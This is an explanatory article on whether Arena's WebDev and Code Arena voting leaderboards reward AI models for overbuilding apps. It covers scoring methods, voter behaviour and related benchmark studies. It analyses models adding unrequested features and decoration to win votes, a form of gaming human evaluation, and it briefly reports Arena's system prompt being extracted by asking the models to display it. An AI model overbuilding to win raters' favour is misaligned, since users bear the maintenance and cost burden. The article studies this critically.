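# Do public voting leaderboards push AI models to overbuild code and web apps?

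## What are WebDev Arena and Code Arena, and how do votes become a ranking?

Arena, run by a company of the same name, is a website where anyone can type a request, receive answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The company turns the votes into public leaderboards, with separate boards for text, web development, images, video, search and other uses. The web development board ranks models by the apps they build. Its votes came from a system called WebDev Arena starting in December 2024. Since November 2025, they have come from Code Arena, a rebuilt version of that system.

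The site began as Chatbot Arena, a university project by members of LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced it in May 2023 in *Chatbot Arena*, with a first table of chess-style ratings. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024, and described it as one of the most cited rankings in the field. The project moved to its own site in September 2024 for independence and long-term growth, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In 2025 the Berkeley team turned the project into a company, LMArena, and raised $100 million in seed funding. The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, when it reported more than 5 million monthly users.

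The public boards are free to use. Arena makes its money by selling evaluations, and its *FAQ* lists model labs among the buyers, so its customers can include labs it ranks. Constantin reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) that revenue from this service had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June 2026.

### One battle on WebDev Arena

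Arena calls a single comparison a battle. On WebDev Arena, a battle started with a prompt, such as Arena's example "Build a simple chess game". The site sent the prompt to two models, along with standing instructions on how to build the app. Each model replied in a fixed format with a written plan, a list of the software libraries the app needed, and the code in a single file. The code had to use React, a popular library for building web interfaces. The site installed the libraries and started each app in its own small virtual machine. The user could use both apps side by side, then voted for the left one, the right one, a tie or "both bad". The site showed the models' names after the vote.

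In *WebDev Arena*, a blog note from December 2024, the programmer Simon Willison described a battle he ran. He asked for a tool that would find the headings in a web page after he pasted in its HTML and address. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an openly licensed model, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced apps that looked almost the same. Both had a field for the address, a box for the HTML and a button marked "Parse HTML", but Claude's also had sample text in the empty fields. When two apps are this similar, a detail such as the sample text can decide a vote.

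Willison's prompt began with "No React, just HTML + CSS + JavaScript", but both models built React apps because Arena's standing instructions called for React. Voters on WebDev Arena were therefore judging apps shaped by Arena's instructions as well as their own, and could not always get a plain app without React when they asked for one. Arena conceded that the single-file format was also unrealistic, because working software usually has many files.

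### What Code Arena changed

A model on WebDev Arena wrote its app in one go. On Code Arena it works as an agent, acting in steps and getting the results of each step before it continues. It has tools to create, read and edit files and to run commands. If a user asks for a text editor with a dark mode, for example, the model plans the work, creates the files and revises them. The user can watch the app being built and ask for changes in further turns, and the system logs every action the model takes. The session ends with the same kind of pairwise vote as on WebDev Arena.

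Users must open both previews before the voting buttons appear, according to Arena's help pages (Arena, 2026). They can also read the code, but the instructions don't require it.

Code Arena also started with an empty leaderboard. Arena did not carry over votes from WebDev Arena because they came from a different environment and scoring system. A score of 1,300 on the old leaderboard is not comparable to 1,300 on the new one, since each was earned against a different set of models and on a different task.

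The new board, which still has the label WebDev, grew quickly. It had 95,449 votes on 34 models on 9 January 2026, and 391,241 votes on 90 models by 19 June, according to Arena (2026). Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records how the task grew as well. In February 2026 the company split the board in two, with one ranking for single-page HTML and another for React apps of several files. In July it opened a further ranking for "fullstack" apps, in which, as Arena describes it, the agent can also set up databases and logins, search the web and run any command in a terminal. (Agent Arena, a separate ranking from June 2026, relies on more than votes.)

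Most people still ask for things they can judge by looking and clicking. Arena sorted more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts into seven overlapping categories. The largest, at about 29%, was sites and apps modelled on a known product or interface, such as a copy of the Windows 95 desktop.

### From votes to scores

Arena asks people to choose between two answers rather than grade them. According to Chiang and colleagues, it is hard to get so many voters to apply the same marking scheme, while almost anyone can say which of two answers is better. The votes give the company a long list of results, each of the form "model A beat model B".

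LMSYS first turned this list into ratings with the Elo system from chess, which updates both players' ratings after every game. The winner takes a few points from the loser, and takes more when the result is more surprising. Arena used a constant of 4, according to realcwl, a personal blog on the method, so a model's rating changed by 4 times the difference between its result (1 for a win) and its expected result. If two models were rated equally, the expected result was 0.5 and the winner gained 2 points. A model with a 30% chance of winning gained 2.8 if it won.

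This rating system gives recent games more weight than old ones. That suits chess, where players improve and decline, but an AI model stays the same from one battle to the next. Running the same votes through the system in reverse order produces a different ranking. In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that uses all the votes at once, regardless of their order. WebDev Arena and Code Arena have both used it.

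The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model one number, its score. The chance that model A wins a vote against model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))**

Chiang and colleagues write the formula with the constant *e* in place of 10 and without the 400. The base of 10 and the scale of 400 come from chess. They change the units without changing the predictions, and Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic".

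To find the scores, a computer starts with a guess for every model and uses the formula to calculate how probable each recorded vote was. It then adjusts all the scores together until the full set of votes is as probable as possible. A win over a strong model raises a score more than a win over a weak one, and two models that have never been paired in a vote can still be compared through shared opponents.

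If A leads B by 147 points, the exponent is −147/400, or about −0.37, and 10 to that power is about 0.43. A's chance of winning is then 1/1.43, or about 70%. A 77-point lead gives 1/1.64, or about 61%. Equal scores give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%. These percentages apply only to votes that pick a winner, because the plain formula doesn't include ties, although Chiang and colleagues note that the method extends to them.

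First place can thus mean a large lead or a small one. In the early table that Willison reproduced, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led WebDev Arena with 1,213 points, against 1,017 for an experimental Gemini model from Google. By the formula, Claude would win about 76% of their battles. In January 2026, an Anthropic model led Code Arena by 30 points over the runner-up from OpenAI, which means it would win 54% of battles between the two.

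### How sure is a score?

Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and Arena publishes a confidence interval with it. The example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's public ranking code, uses 95% intervals. If Arena collected a new set of votes many times and calculated an interval from each set, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that an unlimited number of such votes would give.

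On 9 January 2026, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) had the OpenAI model in second place at 1,481 ± 17 points and another Anthropic model in third at 1,479 ± 10. The Anthropic model's interval falls entirely within the OpenAI model's, so the scores don't establish which is better. The OpenAI model's interval is wider because it had only 1,647 votes, compared with 5,445 for the Anthropic model. Halving an interval takes roughly four times as many votes.

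Arena now prints each model's "rank spread" next to its rank. This is the range of places the model could hold given all the models' intervals. A model's best possible place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. The OpenAI model's interval ran from 1,464 to 1,498, and only the leader's interval, which began at 1,501, was wholly above that, so its best possible place was second. A model's worst possible place is one plus the number of rivals whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. The OpenAI model had four such rivals, so its worst possible place was fifth and its rank spread was 2 to 5.

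Confidence intervals account for chance variation in which votes came in, but not for voters' shared tastes. If voters as a group are biased toward animated buttons, a hundred thousand more votes will narrow the interval, but the score will still include that bias.

An Arena score also doesn't show why people chose one output over another. Code Arena's launch post lists functionality, usability, fidelity to the request, design and taste as things evaluators assess, and a single score combines them all. A model may have won because its rival's app crashed, because its own app did what the prompt asked, or because its app looked polished. Separating these reasons takes further analysis. Arena's style control, a statistical correction for length and formatting, is one attempt.

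### How a vote can reach a model

Votes can influence later models only through what developers do with the votes, because the models on Arena do not learn during a battle.

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the text in very large collections of writing and code. In the second stage, called post-training, they shape its behaviour with examples of good work, people's preferences, and rewards for results such as code that passes its tests. Most of a model's habits as an assistant come from post-training, including how much it writes when someone asks for a small program.

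Preferences often enter post-training through a reward model. The developer collects pairs of outputs, with a record of which one a person preferred, and trains a separate model to predict the choice. This usually uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, with outputs in place of players. The reward model can then score millions of new outputs without human raters, and the developer trains the main model to produce outputs that score higher. The main model therefore learns to produce what the people in the data liked, so if they tended to pick the app with more features, it will tend to add features.

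Votes can also influence a model through its developer's choices, without a reward model. A company may try several versions of a model on Arena and release the one voters liked best, or it may see that its model ranks low on the web board and tell its engineers to work on visual design.

The company has been open about wanting such influence. In a 2025 post, LMArena told its users that their preferences had already changed how models are trained and which ones get released, and that it shares some of the data it collects with developers. Arena's *How It Works* page, which explains the site to voters, also mentions this sharing. These are general statements by a company with an interest in being influential. In the 2025 post, LMArena did not name any model that changed because of votes or say whether the changes led to bigger apps, better ones or both.

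### Elaborate is not the same as overbuilt

Given the chess prompt, one model returns a board on which two people can move pieces by the rules. Another adds a computer opponent, a clock, a list of past moves, sound effects and colour themes. The second app is more elaborate, meaning it has more features, visual detail or code than a plain solution to the same prompt. The term implies neither praise nor blame.

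Overbuilding means adding features, files, layers of abstraction or decoration that the user did not ask for and would not want after considering the drawbacks, which may be extra time, money, code to read and maintain, or a program that is harder to use. Whether an app is overbuilt therefore depends on what the user wanted. If someone asks for a simple chess game for a school website and then has to find and remove a clock and sound effects, the app is overbuilt for them, though another person with the same prompt may be delighted with the extras.

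The wording of the request matters as much. In one Code Arena prompt that Arena quotes, the user asked for a chess game with a move history and an optional computer opponent. The plain board would not meet that request, and the user asked for most of what is in the elaborate version. Another user wanted a tool for plotting a function and its derivatives, with everything on one screen, and added "make it simple and easy to use". An app with five extra panels would go against that request, however good it looked.

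So a count of features or lines of code can show that an output is elaborate, but to tell whether it is overbuilt, one also needs to know what the user asked for and preferably what happened to the code afterwards.

### Three claims

The idea that voting leaderboards push AI models to overbuild combines three claims. Each needs its own evidence, because one could be true while the next is false.

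1. **Votes reward elaboration.** Given two apps for the same prompt, voters tend to choose the one with more features or visual detail, even where the plainer app does the job. The evidence has to come from the votes and from experiments with people who compare apps.
2. **Developers train for votes.** They use Arena's votes, or substitutes for them, in post-training or in deciding which version of a model to release, and do so in order to rank higher. A rich app from a highly ranked model is weak evidence of this, because a more capable model can also build more. Better evidence would be what developers publish about their training, or a difference between the version they entered on Arena and the one they released.
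3. **The training spreads to agents at work.** A model that learned to win votes with showy one-off apps also adds unrequested code when a programmer asks it for a small change in an existing project. Testing this means looking at coding agents in ordinary work, and ruling out other causes of the same habit.

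## What in the voting setup favours a richer app?

Arena gave every model on WebDev Arena a system prompt, or set of standing instructions. It described the model as "an expert frontend React engineer who is also a great UI/UX designer" (someone who designs how software looks and feels to use) and promised a $1 million tip for a good job. The model had to make the app "interactive and functional", style it with Tailwind (a library of ready-made visual styles), keep to a consistent colour palette and make sure the components were "spaced out nicely". Willison obtained the text in December 2024 by asking for a page that displayed it, which both apps in the battle did. The Arena team later printed it in its own write-up, *WebDev Arena* (Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025).

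The prompt didn't instruct the model to keep the app small or to leave out features the user hadn't mentioned, but it did set a few limits. The model could use a charting library only if the user asked for a dashboard, graph or chart, and it had to use plain grey boxes in place of images and put all the code in one file.

Both models in a battle got this prompt, so it gave neither an advantage. But a model that responded with gradients and animations was following the instructions, while one that returned a bare working form was arguably ignoring half of them. This applies to votes on WebDev Arena, the older of the two systems.

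Arena's fixed answer format also lowered the scores of all four model configurations that the team tested with and without it, for reasons that may have little to do with voters' taste. Without the format, OpenAI's o1 gained 13 points, its o3-mini gained 24 (16 at a higher effort setting), and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained 89. Under the scoring formula, an 89-point gain means that Gemini without the format would win about five out of eight votes against Gemini with it.

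Vichare and colleagues call all four gains statistically significant, but the 95% intervals overlap for o1 and for the high-effort o3-mini, so those two gains are less certain. The Gemini result is a reason to read the leaderboard cautiously, since a gap between two models may come from how well each works with Arena's packaging rather than from how rich its apps are.

### Short requests leave the model to decide

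Half of the requests on WebDev Arena had 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer, and three quarters had 29 or fewer. (The mean was 155 because a few users pasted in very long texts.) Such short requests leave most of the app's details to the model. Someone who asks for a chess game, for example, might not say whether it needs a clock or a computer opponent, so the model decides, and the user finds out what they like when they see two answers side by side.

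Comparing two apps side by side probably helps the richer one. A user who gets only a plain chess board may not miss a clock, but its absence looks like a shortcoming next to a rival app that has one.

Many users didn't write a request at all. Arena's main screen offered sample prompts to click, and Vichare and colleagues found that these supplied a large share of the votes. The five most common requests were:

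| Request | Times used |
|---|---|
| A copy of the code editors VS Code or Cursor | 4,189 |
| A WhatsApp clone | 3,385 |
| A chess game | 3,154 |
| A copy of Hacker News, a news forum | 2,740 |
| A modern-looking Twitter profile page | 2,544 |

Together, these five prompts account for 16,012 requests in a data set of 103,096 votes. Four of them name a real product, and real products have a lot of features. Each working feature a model adds to its WhatsApp clone makes it more like WhatsApp, so on these prompts a richer app is often also more faithful.

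The team then removed duplicate prompts, which cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, a loss of about 40%. A similar exercise on Chatbot Arena, described in LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024), thinned out the most common prompts, mostly greetings, and removed only about 8.6% of votes. The methods differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a much larger share of WebDev Arena's votes clearly came from a small set of repeated requests.

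Removing the duplicates barely changed the ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 kept the top three places in the same order. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank from 117 points to 102, which lowers its expected share of votes between the two from 66% to 64%. The biggest move near the top was an early version of xAI's Grok 3 falling from fourth to seventh, but only about ten points separated those places both before and after.

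So the sample prompts didn't decide which model came first. But the exercise can't rule out a general tilt towards elaborate apps, because the remaining prompts could have the same tilt. Website design, games and clones were the three largest of the eleven topics the team found in its data.

Requests have since become longer. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Arena and several universities, covers 6,858 Code Arena votes from July 2026, with a median prompt length of 68 words. People still make open-ended requests, though. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses 369 requests collected from a private replica of Code Arena inside a company. The median request had 105 characters, about one short sentence, and the team judged that 63.4% left something unspecified.

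### Seven kinds of request

How much room a request leaves also depends on what kind of app the user wants. The seven overlapping categories that Arena uses for Code Arena prompts are:

- **Reference-based design:** a site or app modelled on a known product or interface.
- **Brand, marketing and informational websites:** landing pages, portfolios, company sites and blogs.
- **Data and analytics applications:** dashboards, trackers and admin panels.
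- **Consumer products and platforms:** shops, chat apps, booking services and the like.
- **Gaming:** browser games.
- **Simulations:** physics demos, financial calculators and other models whose inputs the user can change.
- **Content creation and editing tools:** drawing tools, logo makers, diagram editors.

Visual appeal is part of a marketing page's job, so voters are right to reward it there. But someone may have to use an admin panel every day, and decoration that looks good at first can get in the way by the second week. Arena reports that marketing sites, data applications and consumer products make up a growing share of prompts, while the share for games and simulations is shrinking. Single votes cast after a few minutes are therefore increasingly used to judge software that matters mainly for how well it works over long use.

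### What the voter sees and what the voter doesn't pay for

Arena gives voters very little instruction. It asks them to vote for the response they prefer (*How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, 2026) and, on another help page, to decide which answer "best fits your needs". For Code Arena, it also names three criteria: functionality (whether the app does what it is supposed to do), usability (whether it is clear, responsive and intuitive) and fidelity (whether it matches the design or behaviour the user requested). In describing the vote itself, Arena adds "design, taste, and aesthetics".

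Unrequested features could count against an app on fidelity, and clutter could count against it on usability. But none of the criteria covers the size of the code, its security or its price, and a voter would have trouble judging those anyway. In a few minutes, a voter can judge how the app looks, which features it has and whether it crashes.

Voters seem to decide too quickly to have read much of the code. In Chi and colleagues' sample, the median voter voted 188 seconds after the model's last message, and the median site had 1,540 lines of code in 14 files. To read two sites of that length in that time, a voter would have to read about 16 lines a second and never click on the apps. These figures aren't typical of Code Arena as a whole, because the researchers dropped ties, failed builds and votes that came after less than one minute or more than ten. Still, the excluded voters are unlikely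 to have been reading the code either.

Someone who keeps an app also has to understand the code before they can change it, and more code usually means more to understand. They have to keep its libraries up to date too. *WebCoderBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-built web apps, includes vulnerable libraries, outdated programming interfaces, accessibility and maintainability among its dimensions of quality, and an app can do badly on all four but still look excellent in a preview window.

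Voters don't pay for the output either. On WebDev Arena, the model companies covered part of the cost. LMArena thanks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others on its *About* page for the credits that ran the models. Voters also can't take a model's price into account, because Arena hides the models' names until after the vote.

Arena publishes prices next to scores, but its voters don't have to choose a model within a budget. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,654 points at $40 per million tokens, and GLM-5.2, an openly licensed model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1,593 at $3.65. At those scores, Fable 5 would win about 59% of votes against GLM-5.2, at eleven times the price per token. A developer with a budget might well choose GLM-5.2. A longer app also takes more tokens to write, which the price per token doesn't reflect.

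A longer program takes longer to generate, and voters could count the wait against it. Some platforms deliberately prevent this. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a separate voting platform for code, shows the two results only after both models have finished. This is fair to slow models, but it also means that a richer app loses no votes for taking longer to generate.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) shows that a voting setup can make voters deal with more of the needless code they choose. Its extension for VS Code, a popular code editor, offers programmers two ways to complete the line or block they are writing. They vote by accepting one into their own project, so if it contains needless code, they must keep it or delete it. The project collected over 11,000 such judgments, and the paper's abstract reports that the resulting model ranking differs from those of existing evaluations. That difference can't be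 attributed to the burden of needless code alone, because completing a line of code is a very different task from building an app.

Code Arena's fullstack version lets users publish their apps on the web, and Arena now describes the site as "a daily-use tool where real work gets done". Some voters will therefore keep what they build. They will probably vote with more care, but they still vote before they have had to maintain the app.

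The scoring doesn't correct for any of this. Arena's public leaderboard dataset has style-controlled versions of the text, vision, search and document rankings, but not of the web development ranking.

### How reliable does a richer app have to be?

Each extra feature is another thing that can fail. Whether extra features win votes overall depends on how often the app breaks and how voters react when it does. The numbers in the following example are invented and only show how the two effects trade off.

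Suppose a plain app always works. A richer app competes with it and wins 65% of votes when it works, but only 10% when it breaks. If it breaks in a share *b* of battles, then:

**P(richer app wins) = 0.65 × (1 − b) + 0.10 × b = 0.65 − 0.55b**

The richer app wins more than half of the votes when 0.55*b* is less than 0.15, which means when *b* is below about 27%.

| How often the richer app breaks | Its share of votes | Its lead in Arena points |
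|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43% | −49 |
| 27% | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 59.5% | +67 |
| 2% | 64% | +99 |

The voters' taste is the same in every row, but a developer who wants votes should train for plain apps at a breakage rate of 40% and for rich ones at 10%. As models become more reliable, making apps richer wins more votes, even if voters' preferences don't change.

The result depends heavily on the 65% figure. If voters chose a working richer app only 55% of the time, it could break in at most 11% of battles and still win half of them. If they had no preference, any breakage would make it lose more often than it won. Only data on real votes can show how strong the preference is.

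Assuming that the plain app never fails also favours the plain app. Suppose it breaks in 10% of battles, independently of the richer app, that a working richer app beats a broken plain one 90% of the time, and that voters split evenly when both break. The richer app can then break in up to 33% of battles and still win more often than it loses.

A broken feature loses an app votes only if voters notice the failure. If a settings panel looks impressive but its save button does nothing, the app benefits with everyone who sees the panel and is marked down only by those who press the button. Voters have about three minutes for two apps, so many won't press it. Votes therefore depend on the rate of failures that voters notice, which is lower than the true failure rate.

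### Where the setup works against extras

Voters do notice when an app fails outright, which is the design's strongest point. On WebDev Arena, 18% of votes were "both bad", compared with 16% on Chatbot Arena. Vichare and colleagues trace many of these votes to missing libraries, code that wouldn't compile and apps that lost track of their own state. The 18% isn't a crash rate, because two working but ugly apps can also get that verdict, and when only one app crashes, the other normally gets the vote and it counts as an ordinary win. Still, a model whose apps often fail to start can't rank highly just by making them look good.

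Only 7.8% of votes were ordinary ties, compared with 16% on Chatbot Arena. The Arena team concludes that web apps are easier to tell apart than chat answers, which seems right. But a count of ties can't show whether voters told the apps apart by quality or by visible detail.

For most people, running the app is also a better test than looking at the code. A user who wants a working chess game has little reason to care how the program stores the board, as long as the pieces move correctly. A panel of engineers reading the source files would notice maintenance problems but could easily miss that the game is unpleasant to play.

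An open request also invites elaboration. In "Build a basic chess game", one of Arena's published examples, the word "basic" hints at restraint, but it could mean either a game with few features or one that follows the standard rules. The sample prompt that users ran 3,154 times, "Build a game of chess", lacks even that hint. If a model adds a move list and a voter likes it, it's hard to say that either made a mistake.

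The request for a simple derivative visualiser that Arena quotes is far more definite, because the user also wanted to "fit everything onto the screen with no scrolling needed". A richer app can lose the vote here, because the user would see right away if extra panels pushed the graphs off the screen. If the same user had asked for short code with no extra libraries, they would have had to open the files to check, and Code Arena lets people vote without opening them.

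## Do voters prefer more elaborate apps and code?

Arena has measured how much its voters favour longer answers in text chat. The evidence on apps and code is less direct. Researchers have compared votes with experts' choices, ranked websites by their design, and scored features and code separately, but none of them set out to vary how much an app contains while keeping everything else the same.

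### How Arena measures the pull of length in chat

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, the adjustment that Arena uses on its text leaderboard. LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. It suspected that length and formatting were part of the reason.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model explains a vote by the difference in strength between two models. Style control adds the difference in style between their two answers:

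**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength A − strength B + γ × z))**

Here *z* is the style difference in that battle, and γ (gamma) is the weight voters give it. The computer estimates γ and the models' strengths together from the votes. A γ of zero means style made no difference. If γ is positive, part of a wordy model's success is attributed to style, and the model's own score falls.

For length, *z* starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 520-token answer against a 500-token one gives 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gives 20/60, or about 0.33. The gap is 20 tokens both times, but a reader would notice only the second. LMSYS then put all the style measures on a common scale and fitted the model three ways:

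| What the model included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than the rest. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, a weight of 0.249 means that a one-unit advantage in length turns an even contest into a 56% to 44% one, a difference of about 43 Arena points. The weight for lists drops by almost three quarters once the model includes length, so most of voters' apparent preference for lists was a preference for long answers, which tend to contain more lists.

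With both corrections, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. LMArena's follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to the statistical model and found nearly the same weight for length, 0.238.

These weights don't prove that voters like length for its own sake. LMSYS warned that its data were observational and that longer answers may also be better. For example, when a model writes out its reasoning on a hard problem, its answer is longer and more likely to be right. Some of that benefit would appear in the regression as an effect of style. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which would separate the effect of style from that of quality.

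*Style Over Substance* (2025), a study of how people and AI models rate text, found that raters scored answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Some of the short answers may have left out something the reader needed, but a preference for wrong answers over brief ones is hard to explain by quality alone, so the result is another reason to suspect a bias.

### The web development board appears to have no such correction

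Arena's changelog from July 2025 to late October 2026 has no entry that adds style control to the web development board, and Arena's public data have no style-controlled web ranking. A model's web score therefore seems to include any advantage it gets from voters preferring longer or richer apps. In May 2026 the company found two new biases in some of its votes, one favouring the model on the left, and corrected for them on the text, vision, search and document boards, but it did not list web development.

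Arena could not just apply its chat method to apps. In August 2025 it temporarily switched its search board back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes differently there than in chat. Apps differ from chat answers even more than search answers do. They don't have Markdown headers to count, so Arena would have to choose other measures, such as lines of code, buttons, colours or animations.

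Some of those measures also reflect useful functionality. A chess game that detects checkmate needs more code than one that doesn't. If Arena removed the whole effect of code length from the scores, it would also remove credit for checkmate detection, which most chess players want. A useful correction would have to separate code that serves the request from code that doesn't, which a line count can't do.

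### Do experts agree with the voters?

If voters chose apps for their decoration, professionals who tested the same apps carefully might often disagree with them. Two teams have had experts repeat a sample of votes.

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used 10,501 requests from WebDev Arena's public data, each with the code of two apps and the user's vote. Two experts tried the running apps from 100 of these pairs and made their own choices, which matched the original votes 53% of the time.

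The 53% figure is less damning than it sounds, because the two experts agreed with each other only 65% of the time. Much of their disagreement was over whether a pair was a tie. With ties left out, the experts agreed with the voters in 77.9% of cases and with each other in 90%. The sample of 100 pairs also gives the 53% figure a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

*BigCodeArena*, the voting platform where users can run and edit the code, did better. Its team randomly picked 470 votes and asked two programmers with more than five years' experience to judge the same conversations, with up to ten minutes for each.

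| Votes checked | Experts' agreement with voters | Experts' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena, ties included | 53.0% | 65.0% |
| WebDev Arena, ties left out | 77.9% | 90.0% |
| BigCodeArena | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |

On BigCodeArena, voters agreed with an expert about as often as the two experts agreed with each other. BigCodeArena and WebDev Arena collected votes differently, which may explain part of the gap. BigCodeArena recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, gave them detailed guidelines and asked them to hold conversations of at least two turns. It also excluded votes from conversations in which nobody ran the code. WebDev Arena was open to anyone, and many of its votes were on responses to sample prompts.

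Neither check shows why experts and voters disagreed. An expert may reject a voter's choice because the app is gaudy, because a button fails, or because the expert has misjudged what the user wanted. Voters wrote many of the requests themselves, so they often know better than the experts what the user wanted.

Careless votes would not favour elaborate apps if they were random. If 70% of attentive voters prefer model A to model B, and one voter in five chooses at random, A's share of the vote falls from 70% to 66% and its lead shrinks from 147 Arena points to 115. Random votes narrow the gap in this way whichever model builds more. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous, but this filter can't remove a preference that most voters share.

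### What people ask for when they can ask again

BigCodeArena offers a more direct sign that users want richer programs. Its team collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses over five months in 2025, covering ten models and ten programming languages. After reading through conversations, the team noted that most users asked for more features in their later messages.

In one example, a user asked for an event planner and tested the form with a placeholder event. They then complained that the interface was "very boring looking" and asked for more emojis, fun graphics and exciting colours. A first reply that included these might well have pleased this user.

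But these users asked for the extras after seeing a plain version, and each chose which ones to add. A model that guesses in advance may add the wrong ones. The remark about added features is also an impression from reading conversations rather than a count. It doesn't cover people who were happy with the first version and left, and BigCodeArena's ranking excludes votes from conversations with only one turn.

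In 72% of 5,557 sessions recorded by the same project, people tested the program for 30 seconds or less. Sessions with React apps averaged 32 seconds and about six clicks, hardly enough clicks to test every feature of an elaborate app.

The BigCodeArena team also published a pair of apps in which the one with more features won. Both are light sequencers, in which the user switches lights on a five-by-five grid on and off and then plays the pattern. Both can save patterns, but the second app's code also has a speed setting and functions to reset the grid and to load and delete saved patterns. The voter chose the second app, as did nearly all of the AI models the team asked to judge the pair. One pair proves little, and many people would want these particular extras, especially a way to load the patterns they have saved.

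BigCodeArena based its ranking on 4,731 votes, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini ranked highest. The team found a rank correlation of 0.50 between this ranking and WebDev Arena's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation rose to 0.68 when the team used only BigCodeArena's votes on ordinary web pages. At least part of the difference between the two rankings therefore seems to come from the kinds of task people set, though both figures are rough because the rankings have ten models or fewer in common.

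In Copilot Arena, programmers vote by accepting code into their own projects. Its ranking also differs from chat-based ones, so it could help show whether people prefer leaner code at work. But outsiders have little data to tell how much of the difference comes from the programmers' taste rather than the tasks. BigCodeArena's comparison of voting platforms lists only 114 examples for Copilot Arena, against 10,500 for WebDev Arena.

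### Judging design with most of the breakages removed

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) comes closest to testing visual appeal alone. The team gave 30 website and web app briefs to ten commercial tools that build apps from text, such as Lovable, Bolt and Replit. Each tool had up to two attempts at a brief, with up to two repairs per attempt if an error stopped the page from displaying. The raters therefore compared 300 sites that all loaded, whereas on WebDev Arena a model could win because its rival's app crashed.

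The 194 raters, mostly designers, web developers and researchers, made 4,075 choices without knowing which tool had made which site. They had to view each page in full before voting and could not declare a tie. Jung and colleagues worded the question as "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" to get professional judgments rather than personal taste.

The tools' win rates varied widely, with Orchids winning 67.5% of its comparisons and Replit 38.9%. Most neighbouring ranks are uncertain, though, and the interval for Orchids' rating is entirely above those of only the two lowest-ranked tools, v0 and Replit. Several of the tools probably run on the same underlying models, so the team suspects that much of the difference comes from templates, instructions and image sources, and presentation can apparently win votes without a better model.

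The team's description of the winners fits the idea that richer sites win. The best tools produced pages with distinctive typography, better images, several sections and subtle animations, while the weaker ones used generic templates and repetitive grids of cards. But the best tools' pages also had more working controls and fewer broken states, so richness and reliability went together even here. These are the team's own observations, as the raters did not give reasons for their choices and nobody counted the sections or animations.

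A well-designed page can also be sparse. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research in which simple landing pages with little content persuaded more visitors to act than dense ones did. A visitor who wants to book a table or buy a ticket may be better served by the plain page, even if a panel of voters would pick the denser one. UI-Bench deliberately leaves out code quality, loading speed and accessibility, so it can't show whether the winning designs do worse on those measures.

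### Scoring the parts separately

*WebCoderBench* scores each app on 24 separate measures instead of judging which app is better overall. The measures include working functions, visual harmony, crowded or empty layouts, and redundant code. Its 1,572 requests come from real users of a company's AI service.

Three of the measures concern the request. For each request, AI models drafted checklists of what the user had asked for, and human experts corrected them. One user wanted a Pomodoro timer, which divides work into timed sessions, with "a minimalist design" and a sound at the end. The functional checklist has five items: set the duration, start, pause, reset and play the sound. The visual checklist lists the minimalist design and two colours.

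Suppose a model adds a statistics page, a task list and achievement badges to this timer. The app gains nothing on the functional checklist, because the user asked for none of these features, and it may lose marks on the visual checklist, because it is no longer minimalist. An Arena voter who likes the badges could still choose it. If researchers collected votes on apps that also had checklist scores, they could measure how often voters choose the app that scores lower on the user's checklists.

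WebCoderBench doesn't include votes of this kind. The team asked employees of the partner company to rank its 24 measures by importance, then used the rankings to combine the measures into one score. It received 899 responses and kept the 141 that took more than two minutes, including 23 from developers and 2 from designers. The rankings show what people at one company say matters in a web app, which may differ from what they would choose when comparing two apps.

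The team tested 12 language models and 2 agents, and none came first on every measure, which shows that the different parts of quality don't always go together. A single ranking by votes can't reflect all of these differences.

Asking ordinary voters to score each aspect separately might not help much. *Style Over Substance* tested separate ratings for different qualities of a text. AI raters got better at accounting for factual accuracy, but crowd workers' ratings did not significantly improve. Web apps may be different, because anyone can see that a button doesn't work, while spotting a factual error takes knowledge.

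### AI judges have weaknesses of their own

Developers who want more judgments than people can supply may use an AI model as the judge. If the judge rewards elaborate code for the wrong reasons, any training based on its judgments will do the same.

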